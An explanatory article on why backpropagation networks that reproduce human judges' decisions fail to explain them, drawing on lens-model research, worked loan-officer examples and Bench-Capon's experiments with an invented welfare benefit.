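# The Black-Box Problem in Backpropagation Networks: Predicting Judgments Without Explaining Them

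## What is a backpropagation network, and how is it used to model a judge?

A backpropagation network is a layered neural network that learns from examples. For each example, a computer compares the network's output with the desired output, passes the error backwards through the layers, and adjusts each weight to reduce it. Researchers have trained such networks to reproduce human judgments, and a trained network can give much the same answers as the person it models. However, it is hard to tell from the weights which information drove an answer or how the network combined that information. This difficulty, known as the black-box problem, matters most to people who study judgment, because they usually want to know how a doctor or a lender reaches an opinion, and they learn rather little about that from a network that only reaches the same opinion.

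### Judgment analysis

A loan officer might score each applicant from 0 to 4. The applicant's file holds three pieces of information, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how steady their income is (x1), how low their debt is (x2, where 1 means almost no debt), and a rating of their postcode (x3). These pieces of information are called cues. The officer is the judge, the field's term for any person, panel or system whose judgments somebody wants to model.

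Judgment analysis is the study of how a judge uses cues, by fitting a model to many of that judge's judgments. The usual model is a linear regression:

score = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·x3 + error

The analyst collects files that the officer has scored and uses a computer to find the values of b that minimize the sum of squared errors. The coefficients b1, b2 and b3 are the cue weights, which measure how much each cue counts in the model of the officer. The analyst can compare the weights directly if the cues share a common scale.

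A tiny case shows what comes out. Suppose there are eight files, one for every combination of zeros and ones on the three cues. The officer gives a 4 to the two applicants who have both steady income and low debt, whatever their postcode, and a 0 to the other six. Least squares yields

predicted score = −1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0·x3

In the equation, income and debt have equal weight and postcode has none, which describes this officer fairly well but not perfectly. The equation predicts a 3 where the officer gave a 4, and a 1 for applicants with only one of the two merits, to whom the officer gave nothing.

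Real studies use more files and usually more judges. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists one in which 43 bank loan officers used five cues to judge which of 60 large companies had gone bankrupt. Their judgments correlated 0.51 with what had happened. In another, three experienced loan officers used seven cues to judge whether 119 firms could repay a loan, and the correlations were 0.53 for big firms and 0.58 for small ones.

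The method began as a way of imitating judges. The Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022) collects the recollections of several people involved. One of them, Joe Ward, worked with Ray Christal and Bob Bottenberg at Lackland Air Force Base on assigning personnel to jobs so as to maximise the total value to the Air Force. Nobody could tell them what each person was worth in each job, but counsellors were already placing people by judgment. The three therefore decided to fit regressions to the counsellors' decisions and use the predicted values to fill the gaps. They called this "policy capturing". Tom Stewart came to dislike that term, and he and Ray Cooksey, who wrote the standard textbook, prefer "judgment analysis". In their strict sense of the term, the analyst must also model the thing being judged and use realistic cases.

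### The lens model and its equation

Modelling the thing being judged matters because an officer may apply a rule faithfully and still be wrong about who repays. Analysts model both the judge and the thing being judged with the lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge cannot observe the quantity of interest directly and has to infer it from the cues, as if seeing it through a lens. Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical judgment in 1955. He had 10 clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in their Rorschach (inkblot) responses, then compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47.

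The double-system version of the model consists of two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the criterion, the true value of whatever the judge is trying to estimate; for the loan officer that might be the share of the loan the applicant eventually repays. The other predicts the officer's score. The lens model equation then connects the officer's accuracy to the two regressions:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

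Each term is a correlation.

- ra is achievement: how closely the officer's scores track actual repayment.
- Re is environmental predictability: how closely actual repayment tracks the repayment that the first regression predicts. If the cues carry little information about who repays, Re is low and no officer could do well with them.
- Rs is consistency, which some writers call cognitive control: how closely the officer's actual scores track the scores that the second regression predicts.
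- G is matching, or linear knowledge: how closely the predictions of the two regressions track each other. It reaches 1 when the officer's cue weights stand in the same proportions as the weights that best predict repayment.
- C is unmodelled agreement: the correlation between what the two regressions leave over, their residuals.

The equation is an identity. To prove it, we can split actual repayment and the officer's score each into a predicted part and a residual. Least squares makes each residual uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both sets of predictions, which are weighted sums of cues. So the covariance of repayment and score is the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two residuals. Dividing by the standard deviations of repayment and score turns the first term into G·Re·Rs and the second into the term with C.

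Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation gives about 0.53, close to the observed 0.55 (an average of products need not equal the product of averages). Nearly all of the 0.53 comes from the first term, so many analysts are content with linear models. But a small C shows only that the judge and the world rarely depart from a straight line in the same way, not how often the judge departs from it in ways the world does not.

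Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, mention configurality as one reason C may differ from zero. Configurality means that the meaning of one cue depends on another, as in the loan officer's rule. If repayment also depended on having both income and low debt, both regressions would miss the same pattern and C would be positive. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rs, because Rs can be low even when the judge is consistent. The officer applies the same rule to all eight files, yet the correlation between actual and predicted scores is only 0.82 because a straight-line model cannot represent that rule.

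### A network for the loan officer

A network can follow it. Between the inputs and the output it has hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and computes a nonlinear function of the result. The one below has three, and its weights are round numbers for the sake of easy arithmetic:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x3)

h3 = max(0, x3)

y = 4·h1 + 2·h2 − 2·h3

The function max(0, ·) leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The −1 inside h1 is a bias, a constant that sets how large x1 + x2 must be before the unit's output rises above zero. The output y is the predicted score.

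Since h2 and h3 are the same function of postcode, and the output adds one twice and subtracts the other twice, they cancel for every applicant. What remains is

y = 4·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

| Income x1 | Low debt x2 | Postcode x3 | h1 | 2·h2 − 2·h3 | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 | 2 |
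| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |

The network therefore models the officer as wanting both steady income and low debt. Postcode has no effect on the score, even though four of the network's weights are attached to it. Income and debt interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Raising income from 0 to 1 leaves the score at 0 when debt is heavy (x2 = 0), but lifts it from 0 to 4 when there is almost no debt.

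Income therefore has no single weight in the officer's rule. Citing 1970 work by Hillel Einhorn, Kaufmann and colleagues write in a note to their account of the lens model that when cues do not simply add up, the relative importance of any one of them may be difficult or impossible to assess. This difficulty is already present in the officer's rule before anyone builds a network.

### One step of backpropagation

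Training normally starts from small random weights and improves them through many small corrections. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set out the procedure that made this practical for networks with hidden units; David Parker and Yann Le Cun found variants independently. Hidden units had been hard to train because the examples specify only the final answer. A loan file, for example, doesn't include the correct value of h1. The procedure instead calculates how much the final error would change if a given weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error.

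One correction to the example network shows how the mechanism works. A new applicant has steady income, low debt and a postcode rating of 0, coded as (1, 1, 0). The officer gives the applicant a 3, perhaps because he or she feels less generous than before.

The forward pass computes the network's answer. Here h1 = 1, h2 = h3 = 0 and y = 4. The error e is the output minus the officer's score, 4 − 3 = 1, and the quantity to reduce is ½e², which equals 0.5. (Squaring treats overshooting and undershooting alike. The ½ is there only so that the derivative comes out as plain e.)

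The backward pass starts at the output. The weight from h1 to the output is 4, and a small change in it alters y by that change times h1. The gradient, the rate at which ½e² rises as the weight rises, is therefore

e × h1 = 1 × 1 = 1

For the weight from x1 into h1, which is 1, the path is longer. A change there first alters h1, in proportion to x1, and then reaches the output through the weight of 4. The chain rule multiplies the links:

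e × 4 × (slope of h1) × x1 = 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4

The slope is 1 because h1 is above zero, where max(0, ·) passes its input straight through.

Training now subtracts a small fraction of each weight's gradient, set by the learning rate, from that weight. At a rate of 0.01, the output weight goes from 4 to 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.99, and the weight from x1 goes from 1 to 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96. The same calculation changes the weight from x2 to 0.96 and the bias from −1 to −1.04. The postcode units output 0 for this applicant and, by the usual convention for a unit exactly at zero, pass no error back, so their weights do not change. Running the same case again gives an h1 of 0.88 and a score of about 3.51, so one step has closed nearly half the gap.

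The computer repeats this over all the cases many times, either correcting the weights after each case or, as Rumelhart and colleagues did, adding up the gradients over the whole set first. One of their tasks was to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence of symmetry, so the network cannot do this by adding up separate contributions and needs hidden units. Two hidden units were enough, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Rumelhart and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped function in their units instead of the loan example's max(0, ·), but the choice makes little difference to the method.

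The officer's judgment enters the calculation only as the 3 in 4 − 3. The calculation doesn't include the officer's reason for giving a 3, so the correction would be the same whether the officer doubted the applicant's employer or was in a bad mood. The rule only adjusts the network to match the officer's scores. If a version of the network without h2 and h3 had the same total error on the files, it would be an equally good model by that measure.

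### Why analysts turned to networks

The appeal of a network was its flexibility. *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* (Yoon, He and Bolton, 2016) gives two reasons for looking beyond regression. First, people do not always combine cues linearly, especially when under time pressure, going on intuition or matching a situation to patterns they remember. Second, regression leaves it to the analyst to find cues that add up sensibly. An analyst who suspected that the loan officer wanted both merits at once could put the product x1·x2 into the regression, and that would reproduce the eight extreme files perfectly. It would be slightly off for the files in between. For example, an applicant at 0.75 on both cues would get 2.25 where the network gives 2. The bigger problem is that the analyst has to suspect the pattern first. With a network, nobody needs to specify how the cues combine,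 because training finds some combination that works.

The hidden layer gives the network this freedom. Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, point out that a network with no hidden units, a suitable S-shaped output and the matching error measure is the same as logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. With a hidden layer of enough units, the network can approximate any continuous function of the cues. In marketing, *A Comparative Analysis of Neural Networks and Statistical Methods* attributes the better predictions of networks to this ability, and in particular to consumers' use of noncompensatory rules, in which a good value on one cue cannot make up for a bad value on another. The loan officer applies such a rule to heavily indebted applicants.

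Cooksey wrote in 1998, in a comment collected by the Brunswik Society, that judgment analysis does not strictly require linearity and that the field needed models that were nonlinear from the start. He also expected many colleagues to stay with the linear model if a nonlinear one predicted only a little better. They had some reason to, because a more flexible model is not necessarily more accurate. Dybowski and Gant describe a 1994 comparison on 22 data sets, none chosen with judgment analysis in mind, in which a neural method came first only once. The researchers who ran it still thought that carefully trained networks performed best or nearly best in almost every case.

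The proof of the lens model equation needs residuals that are uncorrelated with the cues, and only the linear regressions guarantee that. An analyst who replaces the regressions with networks can still compute achievement, predictability, consistency and the rest, but the terms no longer add up to ra, as Yoon and colleagues note of their own network version.

Yoon and colleagues, who were proposing a different kind of network for analysing judgments, observed that earlier work had used backpropagation networks to mimic human judgments rather than to analyse them. They suggested that this was probably because backpropagation networks are black boxes. An analyst cannot easily determine why such a network makes the predictions it makes, but can do so with a regression-based lens model. Yoon and colleagues made this suggestion in passing and did not survey the field to test it, though it is consistent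 with the example above. Three of the four numbers in the loan officer's regression are cue weights, but none of the example network's sixteen connection weights and biases is the weight of a cue in the officer's judgment.

In the sense that matters for judgment, a model is a black box if people can observe its answers but cannot readily understand the grounds for them, even when they can print out all sixteen of its weights. Dybowski and Gant similarly describe the complaint as being about how a network gets from a particular set of inputs to its output. They tie it to the intended user, because what a specialist can follow may mean nothing to a clinician. They see no objection to using a black box meant only to predict, provided that somebody has tested it thoroughly and keeps monitoring its performance.

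Some people can interpret some networks. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one on two family trees, one English and one Italian, and could tell from the weights that one hidden unit mainly separated the nationalities while another encoded a person's generation. They had shrunk all the weights slightly after each change to make them easier to interpret. They had also drawn up the family trees themselves, so they knew what to look for. An analyst who trains a network on a loan officer's files is in a worse position because the analyst doesn't know the officer's rule.

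## What is the difference between mimicking a judge and explaining a judgment?

A model fitted to the loan officer's files mimics the officer if it reproduces the officer's scores. It explains the scores only if it also uses the same cues as the officer and combines them in the same way. An analyst can easily check whether the scores match, but matching scores don't establish that either of the other conditions holds. It is harder to check whether the model uses the same cues, and harder still to check whether it combines them as the officer does.

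### Same answers, same cues, same combination

Suppose that every applicant in the bank's files who has low debt also happens to live in a well-rated postcode, so that x3 = x2 throughout. Then the formula

4·max(0, x1 + x3 − 1)

gives the officer's score on every file, although debt does not appear in it. The mistake would come to light only when somebody with steady income, low debt and a badly rated postcode applied. The officer would give that person a 4 and the formula a 0. (Networks trained on invented welfare-benefit cases have gone wrong in a similar way.)

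A model can also have the right cues and the right answers but the wrong combination. Each of these formulas gives a 4 to applicants with both merits and a 0 to everyone else, as long as the cues are all zeros and ones:

- 4·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), in which the total has to clear a bar
- 4·x1·x2, in which each merit scales the other
- 4·min(x1, x2), in which the weaker merit decides

An applicant at 0.75 on both cues distinguishes the three formulas, which give scores of 2, 2.25 and 3. Other differences never show up in the scores. An officer who checks income first and stops reading if it is 0 gives the same scores as one who always reads the whole file, so the analyst would have to watch them read to tell them apart.

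### Hoffman's paramorphic models

The psychologist Paul Hoffman called models of this sort paramorphic, a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but their crystals differ, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) argued that an equation fitted to someone's judgments is like the chemical formula. It accounts for some properties of the judge and is useful for prediction, but nobody knows how completely or accurately it represents the underlying process.

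Hoffman's demonstration takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the equation

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

predicts a judge with 95% accuracy from two cues, X and Y. The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so for positive cues J = X + Y predicts the judge exactly as well. The analyst has no grounds for deciding that the judge squares things and takes roots, or that the judge simply adds. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process.

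This did not trouble Hoffman much, who used "mental process" to mean only a functional relationship between the information and the judgment. A model that predicts well describes that relationship adequately. On this view, scientific models need not resemble some "actual" state of affairs inside the organism. That position is reasonable for forecasting but less satisfactory for comparing judges or studying the effects of training, which Hoffman also wanted to do, because both require the analyst to interpret the weights.

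Hoffman knew that the weights could mislead. Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.4 with one cue and 0 with another, while the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. With all variables on a standard scale, the regression weights are

β1 = (0.4 − 0 × 0.707) / (1 − 0.707²) = 0.8

β2 = (0 − 0.4 × 0.707) / (1 − 0.707²) ≈ −0.566

The second cue gets a substantial negative weight because it helps remove irrelevant variation from the first. It would get the same weight if the judge had never seen it. Hoffman therefore proposed relative weights, which multiply each β by that cue's correlation with the judgments and divide by R², the share of the judgments' variance that the regression explains. Here R² is 0.32, so the relative weights are 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 1 and −0.566 × 0 / 0.32 = 0, as they should be. This correction works only if the regression includes the cue that the judge uses. If the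 analyst leaves that cue out, a cue correlated with it gets the weight instead.

### The straight-line fit to the officer's rule

The loan officer's cues cause no such trouble. Let income and debt be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. A quarter of applicants then have both merits and score 4, and the rest score 0, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 16/4 − 1² = 3. The slope for income is its covariance with the score divided by its own variance:

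b1 = (4 × ¼ − ½ × 1) / ¼ = 2

The slope for debt is the same, and the intercept that gives the right mean is −1, which gives the equation from the eight files, −1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2. Its predictions are −1, 1, 1 and 3, with a variance of 2, so it explains two thirds of the variance in the scores. Income and debt each have a relative weight of one half, and postcode has a weight of zero.

Now imagine a more generous colleague, who gives a 4 to anyone with either merit. The same arithmetic yields 1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2.

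| Income x1 | Low debt x2 | "Both" officer | Linear fit | "Either" officer | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The regression gives the two officers identical cue weights and explains two thirds of the variance for each. Only the intercept differs, which an analyst would probably interpret as one officer being more lenient overall. But the officers follow different rules. The first counts low debt in an applicant's favor only if the applicant also has steady income, while the second doesn't require steady income if debt is low.

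A weight of 2 on income correctly gives the average difference in score between applicants with steady income and those without. But under either rule, no individual applicant gains 2 points from steady income, which is worth 4 points to some and nothing to others. The regression coefficients are easy to read, but that does not mean they describe how the officer decides.

### Models that outpredict the clinicians

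A model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians elsewhere had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

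Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and correlated the regression's predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. Of the 29 psychologists, 25 did worse than their own models. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

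The lens model equation shows where the gain comes from. A linear model of the judge is perfectly consistent with itself and has no residuals, so its accuracy is just G·Re. Subtracting the judge's own accuracy leaves

gain = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The first term is what the judge loses by departing from their own linear policy. The second is what the judge gains if some of those departures are well founded. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, matching was 0.68, predictability 0.46, consistency 0.77 and C 0.08, so the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05. The difference is close to the observed gain of 0.03.

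Goldberg's explanation was that people get tired, bored and distracted, and a regression removes the resulting noise while keeping their strategy. The results from averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings support this. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of them correlated only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

However, a model can predict outcomes better than the judge it mimics even when the judge's scores contain no noise. Suppose that applicants with neither merit repay none of their loan, those with one repay half, and those with both repay all of it. The scores of an officer who insists on both merits correlate only 0.82 with repayment, because they treat applicants with one merit like those with none. The straight-line model of that officer correlates 1.00 with repayment because it misrepresents the officer's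 rule, scoring applicants with one merit halfway between those with none and those with both.

In an older experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg cites, people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had given to ellipses. The rule multiplied size, shape and shade in pairs and added the products. People's estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, and linear models of their estimates correlated 0.89, although the rule was not linear. Goldberg's own linear models predicted more accurately than most of the clinicians they were based on, but he did not claim to have explained the clinicians. He remarked that using such regressions to explain how they combine cues was "probably somewhat inappropriate". *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) later returned to Meehl's data with models that took account of the scatter of scores within each profile. These fitted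 the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model did and revealed systematic nonlinear patterns that it had missed.

### Random and equal weights

If removing noise reveals a judge's expertise, weights fitted to that judge should be better than weights chosen without reference to the judge. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this that Dawes and Corrigan had carried out on five sets of judgments. They put the cues on a common scale, decided in advance whether each should count for or against, and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each set. They also tried equal weights. Dawes calls such models improper because their weights are not chosen to fit the outcome as well as possible.

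The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual outcome. The last column is for predictions made with the best possible linear weights for those cases.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
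| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well overall as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than those models every time. Accuracy depended on choosing sensible cues, giving each weight the right sign, and adding the cues up consistently. The accuracy of the regressions is no evidence that the judges followed the policies the regressions describe, though they may well have, because made-up policies were about as accurate.

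The reason is what Dawes, borrowing a phrase, calls a flat maximum. Near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the output. Take two uncorrelated cues on a common scale. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. If the cues correlate 0.5, as they often do in real files, the two sums correlate 0.93.

Agreement with the judge is also insensitive to the exact weights. If an officer's policy were X + 2Y, a model with the two weights swapped would still correlate 0.80 with the scores, the same as the average consistency that Karelaia and Hogarth found for linear models of judges. Least squares would not produce the swapped weights from a large number of files, but it might come quite close to them with only a few. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal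 weights do.

Dawes knew of one published exception, Libby's study of 43 loan officers and 60 companies. On average, the officers classified 74% of the companies correctly, and the models of them classified 72% correctly. But several of the financial ratios used as cues had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios to make the distributions more even and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' answers were the same in both analyses, so whether the models did better depended on how the analyst had scaled the cues.

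### What an explanation is for

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Fit, Compare, Evaluate, and Discover Computational Models*, Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2024) write that machine learning usually aims to predict or classify correctly, while judgment research usually aims to understand behaviour in terms of meaningful cognitive processes, though they note important exceptions on both sides. The same difference in aims arises with the large networks that researchers now train to predict people's choices. A good mimic is enough if a bank only needs applications scored while the officer is on holiday, but other purposes require more than mimicry.

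One use of explaining a judgment is to give the judge feedback. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. A network that reproduced the ratings perfectly would also have failed to predict survival. It would be more useful to tell the doctors that they were identifying the right features but combining them badly.

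Explanations also help analysts compare judges. Yoon and colleagues point out that analysts can compare different people's cue weights to see how their strategies differ. A bank might do this if two officers kept disagreeing about the same applicants. This comparison can fail, however, as it does for the officers in the table above, who have identical weights but disagree about every applicant with exactly one merit.

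The bank can't correct an error without knowing what the error is. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, compared linear models of the clinicians in Meehl's data with a linear model of the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians gave too much weight to signs of pathology compared with other information. A teacher could warn trainees about this even if the linear model isn't a literal account of anyone's thinking, as long as the weights show roughly which information affects the ratings, and by how much on average.

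Explanations owed to the person judged must meet a higher standard. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data were used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation, but stating how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. If a firm objects that this would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the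 interests on each side.

If a bank used the example network to make its decisions automatically, printing out the sixteen weights and biases would therefore not satisfy the Court. Telling a rejected applicant that steady income earns 2 points would be easy to understand but wrong, because steady income earns nothing when the applicant has heavy debt. Giving the officer's own reasons would not be enough either, because the network would now be making the decision and the bank would have to describe what the network does.

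Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, doubt that the usual explanation software can meet such demands. It explains decisions after the fact, several explanations may fit the same decision, and the one it gives may not reflect what produced the decision. They think that people want explanations partly to plan what to do next and partly to decide whether anyone deserves blame, and that a merely plausible story serves neither purpose. They propose using simple models such as linear regressions from the start and, in some cases, accepting a loss of accuracy. This has a clear advantage for automated decisions, because a regression that makes a decision also shows how it was made, whereas a regression fitted to a human officer's decisions may not show how the officer made them.

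### Are human judges black boxes too?

A loan officer may also be unable to explain a decision, so it may seem unfair to demand all this of a network. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made a strong case that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Much of their evidence came from experiments on attitudes. In one, researchers gave volunteers either good reasons or hardly any reason to sit through a second series of electric shocks. Those given hardly any reason learned faster and reacted less physically to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another, Bem and McConnell led people to change their opinions and then asked what they had thought a week earlier, and the people reported their new opinions as their old ones.

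Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people say why they did something, they apply general beliefs about what usually causes what. Such reports can be correct when the real cause is prominent and plausible. An officer who says that income matters may be right, but on this account only in the way that an outsider who guessed the same thing would be.

Critics have disputed both the evidence and the reasoning. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review of earlier research selective and incomplete, and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also objected to treating a match between participants' explanations and observers' guesses as a sign that participants cannot see their own processes. This objection is reasonable, because an officer might name income because she knows she used it, while an outsider might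 name it by guessing well. It seems unlikely that people can see their own processes in every kind of judgment or in none, and studies of shocks and changes of opinion involve tasks quite different from an expert weighing a short list of cues.

Hoffman's comparison of stated and fitted weights is closer to the loan officer's case. Two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then divided 100 points among the cues to show how important each had been. For one judge, the points agreed well with the relative weights from the regression. For the other, they differed noticeably, especially on three of the cues. Oddly, the judge whose points disagreed was the one whom the regression predicted better: after Hoffman allowed for the judge's own inconsistency, the prediction was virtually perfect. The linear model left about 18% of the variance unexplained for the judge whose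 points agreed. (Two people are of course too few to establish a pattern.)

Stated weights can also match fitted weights without explaining the judgment. The officer who wants both merits might honestly give 50 points to income, 50 to debt and none to postcode, and the colleague who accepts either merit might give the same points. Both answers exactly match the relative weights from the regression, but neither shows whether one merit is enough or both are required.

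Judges can describe their methods in more detail than a list of points allows, and an analyst can test those descriptions. Hoffman discussed a case from a dissertation by Martin, who had interviewed five counselling psychologists about how they rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. One psychologist said that some scores worked in pairs and mattered only at the extremes. Hoffman described a model that included these pairings and gave more weight to extreme scores. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain linear model reached 0.91. The psychologist had also overestimated the importance of both pairings, and Hoffman suggested that people perhaps like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But a linear model can closely imitate a nonlinear rule, so its slightly better fit does not prove that the psychologist was simply adding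 up scores.

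## Can a network agree with the judge for the wrong reasons?

Yes, a network can give the right answer in 99 cases out of 100 and still do so for the wrong reasons. To detect this, an analyst has to know the right reasons, and nobody knows them for a real loan officer. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon avoided this problem in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993) by inventing the decision rule himself.

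### An invented welfare benefit

Bench-Capon wanted to know whether neural networks were fit for use in law, where a decision needs a justification as well as a correct result. He made up a benefit that pays pensioners' costs when they visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant has to meet all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
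3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and further away if the patient is an out-patient.

The first and last conditions contain interactions. Sex matters only for people between 60 and 65, and a long journey can count for or against a claimant.

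A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which qualified. The other 1,200 consisted of six groups of 200, each built to fail one condition. The program filled in the rest of their details at random, so most failed other conditions as well. Twelve inputs described the claimant, and Bench-Capon added 52 noise inputs to see whether irrelevant information reduced accuracy. He trained three backpropagation networks, with one, two and three hidden layers. On 2,000 new cases, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

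He then tested age by constructing claimants who met every other condition and varying their age from 0 to 100, separately for men and women. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted practically everyone, including young children, and sex made no difference. The network with three hidden layers, which was the least accurate, did respond to age, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of 5. Distance did not affect any network's answers. The networks had reached 99% accuracy with two of the six conditions more or less missing.

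Bench-Capon ran similar experiments with blurred conditions and got broadly the same results, which helps answer the possible objection that real legal concepts are rarely so sharply defined.

### How a condition goes missing

A smaller example shows how this happens. A stricter loan officer accepts only applicants with steady income, low debt and a deposit. The training files contain 12 accepted applicants and 12 refused ones. Of the refused, four were included because they lack steady income, four because they have high debt and four because they have no deposit. Within each group of four, the other two merits occur in every combination.

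Now take a network that makes no use of the deposit at all. It gets the 12 accepted applicants right, along with the eight who lack income or low debt by design. That leaves the four who lack a deposit:

| Steady income | Low debt | Deposit | Officer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | accept |

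The network makes one mistake in 24 files, so its accuracy is 96%. If each refused applicant lacked exactly one merit, the network would wrongly accept all four who had no deposit, and its accuracy would be 83%. If every applicant had steady income and low debt, and half had no deposit, it would be right half the time.

With six conditions it is even easier to miss one. Bench-Capon's own count assumed that a random claimant fails any given condition half the time. If a network has learned k of the conditions, 200·(6 − k) of the refused claimants are there because of a condition it hasn't learned, and each condition it has learned catches half of those still remaining. The number it wrongly accepts is therefore

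200·(6 − k) / 2^k

| Conditions learned | Wrong acceptances out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

Four of the six conditions are enough to reach about the accuracy that the networks achieved. Backpropagation adjusts weights in response to errors, and once a network has learned those four conditions, only about 25 of the 2,400 cases still produce a large error. These errors do little to push the weights towards the other two conditions, and with 52 noise inputs available, training may fit those cases through accidental patterns instead.

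To check this explanation, Bench-Capon tested the networks on refused claimants who each failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. He then retrained the networks on cases of that kind. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on the harder test. They also responded to age, with the correct gap of five years between the sexes, although both thresholds were 15 years too low.

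Retraining gave the network with one hidden layer a much better rule, but its accuracy on the original test stayed at 99.25%.

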